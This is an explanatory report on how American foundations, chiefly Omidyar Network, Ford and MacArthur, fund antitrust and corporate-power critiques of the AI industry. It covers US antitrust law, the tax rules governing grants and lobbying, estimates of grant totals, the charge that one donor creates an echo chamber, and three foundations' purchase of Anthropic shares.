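# Philanthropic funding of anti-monopoly and corporate-power critiques of the AI industry

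## Monopoly, antitrust law and the layers of the AI industry

Since 2019 a group of American foundations has paid for research and advocacy against monopoly in the technology industry. Since 2023 much of that work has dealt with artificial intelligence, especially the claim that a few companies control the chips, data centres, data and models that everybody else needs. The most visible funder is Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar set up in 2004. It supports antitrust enforcement and publicly owned AI infrastructure, and funds outside groups that press for both.

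The grantees take much of their vocabulary from American antitrust law, which limits what large firms may do to stay large or grow. Tax rules partly determine how hard these groups can push to change that law.

### Who may pay for what

A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can do research, teach and go to court, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby legislators only within limits, and it may not support or oppose candidates for office. A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), usually funded by one rich donor, family or company, but it generally may not lobby on legislation or earmark grants for lobbying. It can still give a charity unrestricted money, which the charity may use for lobbying within its own limits.

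A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit. It may also take part in elections, provided this is not its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction for their gifts.

A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business form, not a charity. Its owners get no tax deduction for putting money into it, but they can spend that money on nearly anything legal, including charities, 501(c)(4)s, political campaigns and shares in start-ups. An LLC also does not have to publish its grants, whereas a foundation must list them on its annual tax return.

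Some donors use more than one legal form. According to its *Who We Are*, Omidyar Network pairs a 501(c)(3) foundation with an LLC, and the LLC lets it invest in for-profit start-ups and fund 501(c)(4)s. Foundations can also buy shares or debt. A purchase made both to serve the foundation's charitable purpose and to earn a return is called a mission investment.

### What antitrust law forbids

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. The main statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Congress wrote their prohibitions in general terms, as the FTC notes in its guide to the laws, and left courts to decide which practices are illegal.

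Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, but not monopoly itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, a plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% together with high barriers to entry. The plaintiff must also prove that the firm excluded rivals by some means other than a better product or sharper business sense, for example through exclusive contracts or by refusing to sell rivals an essential input.

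The federal case against Google's search engine depended on both points. Google handled roughly 90% of search queries in the United States, according to the Department of Justice, and had signed agreements making it the preset search engine on billions of phones and computers. Many of those agreements also barred the device maker from preinstalling a competitor. In August 2024 a federal court held that this was illegal monopolisation. Google has appealed, disputing the second point. Mulholland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality.

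Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" lets the antitrust agencies stop a deal because of the risk it poses, before any harm has happened. Horizontal mergers, which are between competitors, are the easier cases. Vertical mergers join a firm to its supplier or distributor, and the agencies challenge them less often because they remove no direct competitor. The agencies' concern with vertical mergers is that the merged firm will withhold something its rivals need.

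To judge a horizontal merger, the agencies start by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score about 1,667. Squaring the shares gives big firms most of the weight. In a market with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent, the index is 2,800, and the smallest firm contributes only 100 points.

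When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which comes to 2*ab*. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that it and the FTC issued in 2023, the agencies presume a merger illegal in either of these cases:

- the HHI after the merger is above 1,800, and the merger raised it by more than 100;
- the merged firm has more than 30% of the market, and the merger raised the HHI by more than 100.

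If the 10% firm in the example above merged with one of the 30% firms, the index would rise by 600, to 3,400, and the deal would fail both tests. The companies could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new competitors are about to enter.

The guidelines describe how the agencies review mergers and do not bind courts. The agencies can also change them, as they did when they raised the HHI thresholds in 2010 and returned to the 1982 figures in 2023. The 2023 guidelines have, however, outlasted a change of president. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under Donald Trump, said the agencies would keep them. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, quotes an FTC lawyer who finds them useful for AI mergers because the field is so volatile. Two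 of the other guidelines are more relevant to AI than the HHI is. The Department of Justice's *Overview* explains that one concerns mergers that would let a firm limit rivals' access to things they need to compete, and another covers minority stakes, which is how the large cloud companies have mostly invested in AI developers.

The two statutes leave a large gap. Section 7 applies only when a company buys all or part of another, and Section 2 only when a dominant firm has shut out rivals by improper means. A company that comes to dominate by building more data centres than anyone else can afford has broken neither law, even if the HHI is very high.

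### Conduct rules and break-ups

A court that finds an illegal monopoly can order the firm to change its behaviour (a conduct or behavioural remedy) or to sell assets (a structural remedy). Congress can impose either kind of remedy by statute on a whole class of companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Reform and Big Tech Firms* lists such proposals, including conduct rules set in advance and structural separation, which bars one company from owning two specified lines of business.

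Courts have now faced this choice twice with Google. In the search case, the government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused in September 2025 and instead banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's AI app, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The government thought this was too little and is appealing as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The second case concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Department of Justice and 17 states asked for the sale of Google's ad exchange and of the server that publishers use, according to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). The judge in that case also chose conduct rules, in September 2026.

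The arguments in the advertising case come up in almost every dispute of this kind. Government lawyers warned that if Google kept all its tools, it could tilt its algorithms in ways nobody outside would notice, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google answered that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working. Both points seem fair. The effectiveness of a conduct rule depends on how well someone can check compliance, for years, inside a system the firm designed. A sale removes the reason to cheat, but it is very hard to reverse if it breaks something.

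### Two views of what the law is for

The dispute over remedies reflects an older one about the purpose of antitrust law. Since the late 1970s American courts have mostly followed the consumer-welfare standard, whose best-known advocate was the judge and scholar Robert Bork. The standard draws on textbook economics, in which a monopolist raises its price and sells less. Some buyers pay more than they would under competition, and others, who would have paid the competitive price, go without. The second loss benefits nobody, not even the monopolist. On this view antitrust exists to prevent such losses, so the relevant evidence concerns price, output, quality and innovation. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979, when it called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription" (JD Supra, *Congress Hears Challenges To The Consumer Welfare Standard*, 2019).

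The anti-monopoly movement rejects this as too narrow. Its members, also called neo-Brandeisians, look back to Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, who thought economic power and opportunity should be spread widely in a democracy. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, presented the movement in *The New Brandeis Movement* as a break with the Chicago economists whose ideas had reshaped antitrust since the 1970s. The movement objects to high prices, but it also considers private power a harm in itself, even when the product is cheap and good. In passages that Lambert and Cooper (2024) quote, Khan argues that dominant corporations sway politics through lobbying, election money and research funding, and that people who live under private autocracy at work and in trade lose the experience of liberty that democracy depends on.

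According to Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, the change of purpose would affect cases at one step, after a firm is found to have excluded rivals in a way that reduced competition. The firm then loses under the neo-Brandeisian standard, but under the consumer welfare standard it may still win if it can show that its conduct lowered prices and raised output. For example, if a cloud company bundled a free AI assistant with its other services until every independent seller of assistants had closed, a consumer-welfare court could well let it off because its customers were paying less. The paper concludes that one can argue for strong or weak enforcement under either standard. This fairly mild conclusion carries some weight because Glick and Bush are not neutral, having both argued that merging firms should get no efficiency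 defence.

The broader view may mean higher prices for customers. In *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 merger case, the Supreme Court treated a larger firm's ability to undercut small rivals as a harm. Hovenkamp (2026) observes in *Merger Law* that the Court later turned decisively against that idea, and that merger law now guards against higher prices, not lower ones. Anyone who counts private power as an injury has to decide how much more customers should pay to disperse it. For now, that question is mostly for legislators. According to the Congressional Research Service, goals other than economic welfare have little influence on how courts decide antitrust cases, so a lawyer still needs to show judges a harm to prices, quality or innovation to win.

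### The AI supply chain

Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, described the AI industry as a stack of four layers: semiconductors, cloud computing, AI models and the interface that people use. He was speaking in Washington at an event held by the Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute, both critics of the industry. Most accounts of this supply chain add data as a layer.

The first layer of the industry is chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train and run large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia's revenue has grown several times over since 2022, mostly from sales to data centres. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design some of their own.

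Most AI developers rent their compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, from cloud companies. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each spends tens of billions of dollars a year or more on data centres and the machines inside them. A newcomer would have to raise money on that scale to match them.

Data is harder to rank. Developers can collect a great deal of text and code from the open web, but they cannot collect records of what people search for, click on and write inside other companies' services. Google, Meta and Microsoft have an advantage because they hold such records from their own services. The order requiring Google to share search data with competitors is an attempt to give them some of that advantage.

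OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. This layer looks less settled than chips or cloud. OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, though both depend on larger companies for compute and capital. There are also open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months.

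The last layer is access to users. People reach assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, browsers such as Chrome, and, at work, Microsoft's office programs. The companies that control these products can choose which assistant appears first.

Google operates at every one of these layers, but an HHI can't capture that because it measures concentration, or how much a few firms hold, within a single market that has to be defined first. The critics care at least as much about companies using their strength in one market to gain an advantage in another. A company strong in cloud computing or search, for example, can favour its own models over those of rivals that rent its machines or need its users.

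Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute (a Ford Foundation grantee), argues that a very small number of companies hold the data and the computing power, and that this gives them political as well as economic power. The corporate-power critique is that the main problem with AI is the unaccountable power of the few companies that control it.

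## The foundations, their grantees and how the money reaches them

Most of the groups that make this argument depend on foundation grants. One of the best known, the Open Markets Institute, began as a programme inside New America, a Washington think tank that also took money from Google. The programme left in 2017, after a dispute in which that money was a major issue.

In June of that year the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking antitrust rules. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets programme, praised the fine in a statement on New America's website. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor to New America, reportedly complained to its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. She dismissed Lynn on 30 August, and his team left with him.

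The two sides gave different reasons. Sarah Miller, a member of the team who later founded the American Economic Liberties Project, said in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) that Schmidt had told Slaughter he would withdraw his funding unless Lynn's group left. A Google spokesperson denied that Schmidt had made any such threat and said New America's funding for the year would stay the same. In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's refusal to keep to the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality.

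Slaughter's emails strongly suggest that money played a part in Lynn's dismissal. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) relays the New York Times' account of the message dismissing him, in which Slaughter said the decision had nothing to do with the content of his work but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". In another email, quoted by Common Dreams (2017), she told him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to think about the funding he was putting at risk for others. The emails don't prove that Google asked for the dismissal, but they do show that a think-tank president worried about how a donor would react to antitrust work. A group that wanted to keep criticising Google plainly needed other donors.

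### The Anti-Monopoly Fund

Several foundations funded anti-monopoly work, and some pooled their money. The Economic Security Project, a nonprofit led by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, set up an Anti-Monopoly Fund and in December 2019 announced its first grants, totalling about $3 million, to 16 organisations including Open Markets. The Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments* (2019) lists eight contributors: the Ford, Hewlett and Nathan Cummings foundations, the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, Justice Catalyst, Way to Win and the Wallace Global Fund.

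In a pooled fund, each foundation pays into one account and the fund's staff choose who gets the money. This suits a foundation that likes the cause but has no staff who know antitrust. Outsiders can't trace any one foundation's dollars to a particular grantee, and the announcement does not break down the contributions. Ford's database provides some of the missing figures for later years. Two entries, *For the Anti-Monopoly Fund to build a robust, sustained, multi-sector anti-monopoly movement* and *Core support for the Anti-Monopoly Fund*, record $975,000 in March 2022 and $750,000 that August.

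Most of the fund's grants were between $25,000 and $300,000, according to the Economic Security Project, and they paid for very different work. Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on internet policy, planned to promote antitrust and regulation to Congress, federal agencies and state attorneys general. The Revolving Door Project would build a public tracker of people who move between the antitrust agencies and the companies those agencies police. Open Markets did opinion research. A film company planned a short documentary about indebted poultry farmers, and the Museum of Capitalism researched the history of the board game Monopoly.

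Some grantees, such as Freedom from Facebook and the Athena coalition, which campaigns against Amazon, mainly targeted technology companies. Others worked on farming or small business. Artificial intelligence does not appear in any of the 16 grant descriptions. The work on AI came later, and some of the same organisations took it on.

### Money for lobbying

By 2022 Congress was considering competition bills aimed at the large technology companies, and the movement's funders wanted a group to campaign for the bills. The Tech Oversight Project started that January. Most of its money came from Omidyar Network and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, according to Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022). Its director, Sacha Haworth, described it as a counterweight to groups funded by technology companies, such as NetChoice,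 which had been advertising heavily against regulation. The companies also lobby directly. In 2020 Facebook spent about $20 million on lobbying and Amazon about $18 million.

Omidyar Network funds this kind of campaigning through its LLC. Its grant list includes $400,000 in November 2023 for Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project. As a 501(c)(4), the group could spend all of it on lobbying. The list also includes $150,000 for the Tech Oversight Project three days later.

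Omidyar turns down unsolicited proposals and finds its grantees through research, events and introductions from people it already funds. Its average award in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000, enough to pay one or two policy staff for a year.

### Omidyar's turn to AI

Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*, published in September 2023, urged other donors to steer generative AI away from both current and extreme harms, with examples ranging from biased automated decisions to bioweapons. In November, the Ford Foundation announced alongside Vice President Kamala Harris that a group of foundations had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Omidyar's share, an initial $30 million for what it called the responsible development of generative AI, followed on 5 December.

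Axios' *Scoop* reported that the $30 million would put immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones (threats to humanity's survival). Omidyar had commissioned focus groups that autumn to help it choose projects, and participants ranked racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property protection above existential risk. Focus groups are a poor guide to which risks are largest, though they can show a foundation what people worry about.

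Omidyar mostly funds work on present-day problems, but its preference for them looks weaker in practice than that report suggests, and it has not treated extreme risks as a distraction. The September paper had listed bioweapons among the harms to prevent, and Omidyar's announcement of the $30 million does not rank immediate risks against existential ones. Two years later, Omidyar Network (2025) endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which calls for large AI developers to have plans to stop their systems from enabling widespread harm, including the development of bioweapons.

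Only part of the $30 million concerned monopoly. Omidyar Network (2023) divided its plans into three areas: bringing more people and viewpoints into AI development, promoting competition and addressing concentrated power, and making sure that workers benefit. The competition area included AI Now, for policy research on oversight and on concentration of power in the technology industry, and Economic Security Project Action, which was to work with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator on proposals for AI governance, including public options for generative AI. It also included investments in venture capital funds whose companies use AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and batteries. The announcement gives no amounts by area, so the $30 million is a poor measure of how much Omidyar spends on criticising large AI companies.

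In 2024 Omidyar narrowed its programme to "technology's role in society", as Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* reported. Until then it had also funded much work on labour, economic policy and social belonging. Its list of policy priorities for 2025 began with curbing the power and influence of large technology companies. Also in 2024, Omidyar Network, Ford and Nathan Cummings together bought shares in the AI developer Anthropic.

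### California, with and without grantees

The new programme is most active in California, where technology bills tend to pass sooner than in Congress. Pluribus News reports that by October 2025 Omidyar had put more than $10 million into the state over about 18 months, funding nonprofits, advocacy groups, research organisations and private companies. In May 2024 the Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation jointly promised, in *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024), to support groups working on equity in AI. Omidyar's share of that promise may well be included in the $10 million, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

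Only some of the California grantees come out of the anti-monopoly movement. Economic Security Project Action and Tech Oversight California, a state project of the group from 2022, do, but Common Sense Media is a children's advocacy organisation and California Common Cause works mainly on elections and open government. Six of the seven bills that Tech Oversight backed in 2025 became law, compared with four of the dozen that Common Cause's technology initiative supported.

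Omidyar also takes positions on bills itself, without making a grant. In 2025 it endorsed 17 AI-related bills in the California legislature and later withdrew one endorsement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nine of the bills. According to Omidyar Network (2025), two of the nine strengthen the state's antitrust law. A third, SB 53, combines rules for frontier developers with a public computing programme.

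Omidyar Network publicly supported SB 53 and had also funded groups that worked on it. One of its representatives testified on the bill at a committee hearing on 11 September 2025, according to *Omidyar Network*, a page in CalMatters' state lobbying database. The next day Omidyar Network (2025) published a further statement in favour. When Newsom signed the bill, Omidyar Network (2025) thanked seven organisations for their work on it, at least five of which had received its California grants. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, calls this kind of arrangement an "echo chamber".

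Letters and press releases carry only the name Omidyar Network. The endorsements presumably come from its LLC, since its foundation told the tax authorities that it did not try to influence legislation in 2024.

Anamitra Deb, the senior vice president who runs the programme, told Pluribus News that the number of bills signed was "a very immediate metric of success". It is not a very good metric, because some of those bills might have passed just as easily without Omidyar's endorsement. Nine of the 17 it endorsed were signed, which shows that it picked bills with decent prospects. Omidyar has continued to endorse bills. In August 2026 Deb (2026) wrote in support of SB 1159, a bill clarifying that California's public records and open meeting laws apply to people and not to AI systems.

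Michele Jawando, previously Omidyar's president, succeeded Mike Kubzansky as its chief executive in the spring of 2026. She is a civil rights lawyer who once managed public policy partnerships at Google, and she co-chairs Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations. In an interview with the Associated Press, which discloses that it receives Omidyar money for its AI coverage, Jawando said the organisation would keep trying to influence state legislatures and would consult more with communities that the industry overlooks. Kubzansky said she rarely starts with confrontation. She may take a milder tone towards the companies, but the programme she described is much the same as before.

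### Ford, MacArthur and the strings on a grant

Ford funds many of the same groups as Omidyar, largely through general support that isn't tied to a specific project. Grantees can spend it on salaries, rent or research as they see fit. In *General support for research*, the Ford Foundation records a one-year grant of $367,500 to AI Now in November 2025. The grant's full title includes the phrase "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry", which nearly summarizes the corporate-power critique, but AI Now decides what to study and what to say about it.

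The Ford Foundation's other grants to the movement have grown. Ford gave Open Markets $500,000 in *General Support* in October 2024 and raised the grant to $715,000 in May 2025. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, received only $25,000 in April 2024, under *General support to challenge monopoly power over markets and society*. Ford later gave the group $875,000 in about eight months, starting with $250,000 in *General Support* in May 2025. The rest came under *Core support for an initiative*, with $375,000 in August 2025 for work where labour, technology and antitrust law meet, and another $250,000 in January 2026.

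A project grant must be spent on a specific task. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, gave the Economic Security Project $100,000 for a meeting of technologists, officials and academics about how to design publicly available AI resources. Project grants give the funder more say over what the grantee works on and leave a better record of what the money was for.

The MacArthur Foundation gave AI Now $2 million in February 2026, more than five times Ford's grant a few months earlier. The stated purpose is to expand AI Now's work on national security and AI. That may well involve the power of large companies, since governments buy military AI from them, but MacArthur did not describe it as antitrust work. In the same round, MacArthur gave $1 million to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, one of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's first grantees, for research on measuring AI's effects on the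 economy and workforce.

### How much money there is

No one can give an exact total for the funding of anti-monopoly work on AI, mainly because of general support grants, which recipients can spend on any of their work. Open Markets, for example, writes about AI but also about farming, news publishing and banks. If a foundation gives it $500,000 in general support, there is no correct figure for how much of that funded AI work. Keyword searches don't help much either. The title of the Ford grant to AI Now refers to concentrated power in the technology industry but doesn't mention AI, and the April 2024 grant to the American Economic Liberties Project is about monopoly in general.

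Intermediaries make the money harder to trace. AI Now used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal existence of its own. Omidyar Network's *Form 990-PF*, the foundation's tax return, therefore lists its 2024 funding for AI Now under the sponsor's name, Aspiration. In the return's list of future payments, the names are misaligned by one row, so $200,000 for AI Now appears next to the Amalgamated Charitable Foundation, which runs unrelated funds. Amalgamated received about $2.7 million for various pooled funds and projects in 2024, and the return does not show who ultimately received it.

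Adding up several funders' totals can also count the same money twice. Omidyar's $30 million is part of the $200 million that foundations pledged in November 2023. Funders also make grants to each other. The Hewlett Foundation's *Omidyar Network* records a $290,200 grant to Omidyar in 2023 for work with historically Black colleges and similar institutions. If Omidyar passed any of it on, that money would appear again among Omidyar's own grants.

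The dates also differ, because Omidyar's website lists grants by the day of approval and its tax return lists them by the year of payment. Omidyar approved $250,000 for EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open AI models, in December 2023 and paid it in two equal installments in 2024.

The two counts below give rough bounds on Omidyar's funding for these critiques of the AI industry in 2024, when its foundation paid out $38.1 million in grants. The lower count includes only grants that were clearly for AI work and went to organisations known for criticising concentrated corporate power. The upper count adds everything else the foundation paid to groups that do substantial work on antitrust or market power, treating all of it as AI funding. It also adds three grants that Omidyar approved for 501(c)(4) organisations between November 2023 and February 2024, on the assumption that it paid them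 in 2024.

| Recipient | Lower count | Upper count |
|---|---|---|
| Open Markets Institute, AI research | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| AI Now, through Aspiration | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Open Markets Institute, general support | – | $150,000 |
| American Economic Liberties Project | – | $350,000 |
| Public Knowledge | – | $150,000 |
| Yale's Tobin Center, digital economy project | – | $100,000 |
| Roosevelt Institute, five grants | – | $830,000 |
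| Washington Center for Equitable Growth, two grants | – | $295,000 |
| **Foundation grants** | **$300,000** | **$2,175,000** |
| Economic Security Project Action | – | $400,000 |
| Demand Progress Action | – | $200,000 |
| Tech Oversight Project | – | $150,000 |
| **All grants** | **$300,000** | **$2,925,000** |

The foundation spent between 0.8% and 5.7% of its 2024 grant money on this work. Even the upper amount, with the lobbying groups included, is about a seventh of what Facebook spent on lobbying in 2020. The foundation made larger single grants for other purposes, such as $1.25 million to the Santa Fe Institute for research on political economy and $1.1 million for a coalition of California workers' groups.

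The bounds depend on debatable choices about which grants to count. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, received $250,000 for research on generative AI and $80,000 for a project on AI and the financial system. Counting both grants as mainly about corporate power would more than double the lower bound, to $630,000. The table leaves out Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which received $300,000 each. Both criticise AI companies, but mostly over bias, surveillance and working conditions.

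The upper count includes too much, because groups like Public Knowledge certainly spent some of their general support on other subjects. The foundation's return reports no transfers to non-charitable organisations such as 501(c)(4)s, and the latest entry on Omidyar's website list dates from March 2024, so the count also omits any grants to such organisations that the LLC approved later that year. That gap probably matters more for 2025, when Omidyar was backing a slate of bills in California. The foundation's public accounts for 2025, which show year-end assets of $412.8 million (Omidyar Network, 2026), do not cover the LLC.

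The answer could be very different for another year. In March 2023 Omidyar approved $7.5 million for Reset, which campaigns on the effects of technology companies on democracy. That grant is larger than all the grants on the 2023 list to Open Markets, AI Now, the American Economic Liberties Project, Public Knowledge and the lobbying groups combined. The total for 2023 therefore depends almost entirely on whether Reset is counted as part of the anti-monopoly movement.

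## Whether the funders compromise the critique

Omidyar Network funds many of the groups that campaign for the same AI bills, which raises the suspicion that the groups agree because they share a donor. Together with the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, it has also bought shares in Anthropic, one of the companies those bills would regulate. This raises a second suspicion, that the funders want the industry to do well.

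### One donor, many groups

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Pluribus News that Omidyar's strategy was to create and fund several nonprofits that form an "echo chamber" with a single source of money. He counts such groups among the technology industry's main opponents, along with organised labour and the businesses that technology has disrupted. Kovacevich speaks for an industry coalition and has an obvious interest in making the charge, but it deserves checking because a legislator who hears from seven groups in favour of a bill may assume that each examined it independently. On SB 53, at least five of the seven groups that Omidyar thanked had received its grants.

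Pooled funds make it harder to see that groups share a funder. Omidyar supports the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which gave $2.4 million to 18 organisations in 2025. Some of them testify in state legislatures, where few people hearing them would know that Omidyar had helped to pay for the testimony.

Shared funding doesn't prove the charge, because donors give to groups they already agree with. Better evidence would be nearly identical wording in letters and testimony, a group that changed its position after receiving a grant, or staff who lost their jobs for disagreeing with the donor. The New America affair, in which the donor was Google's chairman, came close to the last of these.

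Pluribus News did not compare the groups' wording, but its figures allow a rough check on their positions. Six of Tech Oversight's seven bills were signed in 2025, as were four of California Common Cause's twelve. The two lists can therefore share at most four signed bills and one unsuccessful bill, so at least seven of Common Cause's bills were not on Tech Oversight's list. This difference suggests that the groups were not just echoing each other, though they may have divided the work between them. An example of one grantee opposing a bill that another supported would be much stronger evidence of independence, but Pluribus News gives none.

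The timing of the grants is also mostly evidence against Kovacevich's argument. Barry Lynn's team was attacking Google in 2017, two years before the Anti-Monopoly Fund made its first grants. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause have all taken Omidyar's money, but they were founded decades before his philanthropy began. Kovacevich has a stronger case against the Tech Oversight Project. Its funders wanted a group to campaign for particular bills, so its support for those bills should not count as an independent judgment.

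AI is a harder case, because some of the fund's grantees took it up only as foundations began to offer money for it. The grantees may have done so because of the money, or the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have caught the attention of funders and grantees at about the same time.

Pluribus News's reporting on dissent relies on grantees, the people least likely to complain. Every grantee it reached called Omidyar's support vital. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, said that "Omidyar's superpower is convening advocates, then trusting us to lead". Her point about trust is the grantees' reply to Kovacevich, that they set their own positions, but the convening she praises is fairly close to what he is complaining about. Groups that a donor regularly brings together will tend to settle on the same priorities without being told to, and a group that finds a grant vital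 has good reason not to test how much disagreement the donor will accept. General support of the kind Ford gives eases this pressure, but the grantee still has to get it renewed.

Replying for Omidyar, Anamitra Deb acknowledged that a billionaire stands behind the organisation but called its money "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend. Omidyar has contributed $1.94 billion since 2004, but that covers all its causes, and $739 million of it went to for-profit companies. Deb is right about the imbalance, and technology companies also fund more than one group to speak for them, including NetChoice. But Omidyar's grantees could still depend on its money, however much the industry outspends it.

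David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the same charge against the wealthy donors behind AI safety groups, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

Selection probably explains more of the agreement than pressure does. Omidyar chooses whom to approach, so it can find people who already hold a view and pay for them to hire staff and travel to Sacramento. Their view may be sincere, and their arguments are as good or bad as they would be without the grant. But the funding distorts how widely held the view appears. Seven signatures on a letter are poor evidence that a view is widespread if one donor chose most of the signatories. Naming the donor at the foot of the letter would largely solve this. Some news organisations that take Omidyar's money already disclose it to their readers, including the Associated Press and ImpactAlpha, which covers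 investing for social benefit.

### The purchase of Anthropic shares

Omidyar sought out this investment. Soon after OpenAI's boardroom crisis in November 2023, Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar's chief executive, learned that Anthropic was raising money. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, he called a contact there and asked whether the company wanted an investor who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was too late for that round, but soon got a call back about another chance to buy.

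The seller was FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021, as Grigera Naón (2026) recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. FTX collapsed a year later, and its administrators sold the shares to repay its customers. In March 2024 they arranged to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought more than half of those shares.

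Kubzansky called Darren Walker, then Ford's president, and the heads of nearly a dozen other foundations. Some were interested but could not get approval before the auction deadlines. A couple dropped out because their staff doubted the purchase would do any good, and asked why a company with so much money needed theirs. The money would have gone to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic. Ford invested $5 million, Omidyar $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million, and together they got just under 250,000 shares.

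Omidyar Network gave a much smaller number in its announcement of 1 April 2024, writing that it had bought just under 50,000 shares "alongside" the other two. Pluribus News later took this as the total for all three, but it must be Omidyar's part alone. The three paid $7.5 million for 250,000 shares, or $30 a share, and the whole FTX sale works out at the same price. At $30, Omidyar's $1.5 million buys 50,000 shares, which leaves about 167,000 for Ford and 33,000 for Nathan Cummings.

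The funders invested in Anthropic more for its character than for its products. Omidyar Network praised its reputation for transparency, accountability and safety, and liked that 1,000 Americans had contributed to the constitution, the written principles that guide its model Claude. After what it called the governance failures at OpenAI, Omidyar Network hoped that sympathetic shareholders would help Anthropic keep to its mission. Roy Swan, who runs Ford's mission investments, told ImpactAlpha that Anthropic's origins fitted Ford's work on technology and society. Rey Ramsey, the president of Nathan Cummings, called the purchase "the ultimate learning opportunity". Both foundations rarely buy shares directly in a single company.

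Kubzansky's main request was that workers have a say when their employers bring in AI. He imagined Anthropic giving its customers a guide to good practice. But the funders got no special rights with their shares and no side letter, which is a separate agreement giving an investor extra terms. Kubzansky said they were "under no illusions" about their influence, though they hoped for regular conversations with the company.

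All three saw a risk that their good reputations would make Anthropic look more responsible than it was. Each said it was prepared to sell its stake if the company did not live up to its stated values.

That promise is a weak check on Anthropic. ImpactAlpha describes no test for deciding when the company has failed, so each funder would have to make its own judgment about an investment it had publicly praised. A sale would at most embarrass the company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and the three funders own roughly one share in 7,000 even if they have kept everything they bought.

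### What the shares are worth

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. The Chinese financial news site Eastmoney reported in *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) that Anthropic had split its stock ten for one on 17 September. Each share the funders had bought for $30 therefore became ten shares, worth $830 in total at the listing price, or nearly 28 times what they paid.

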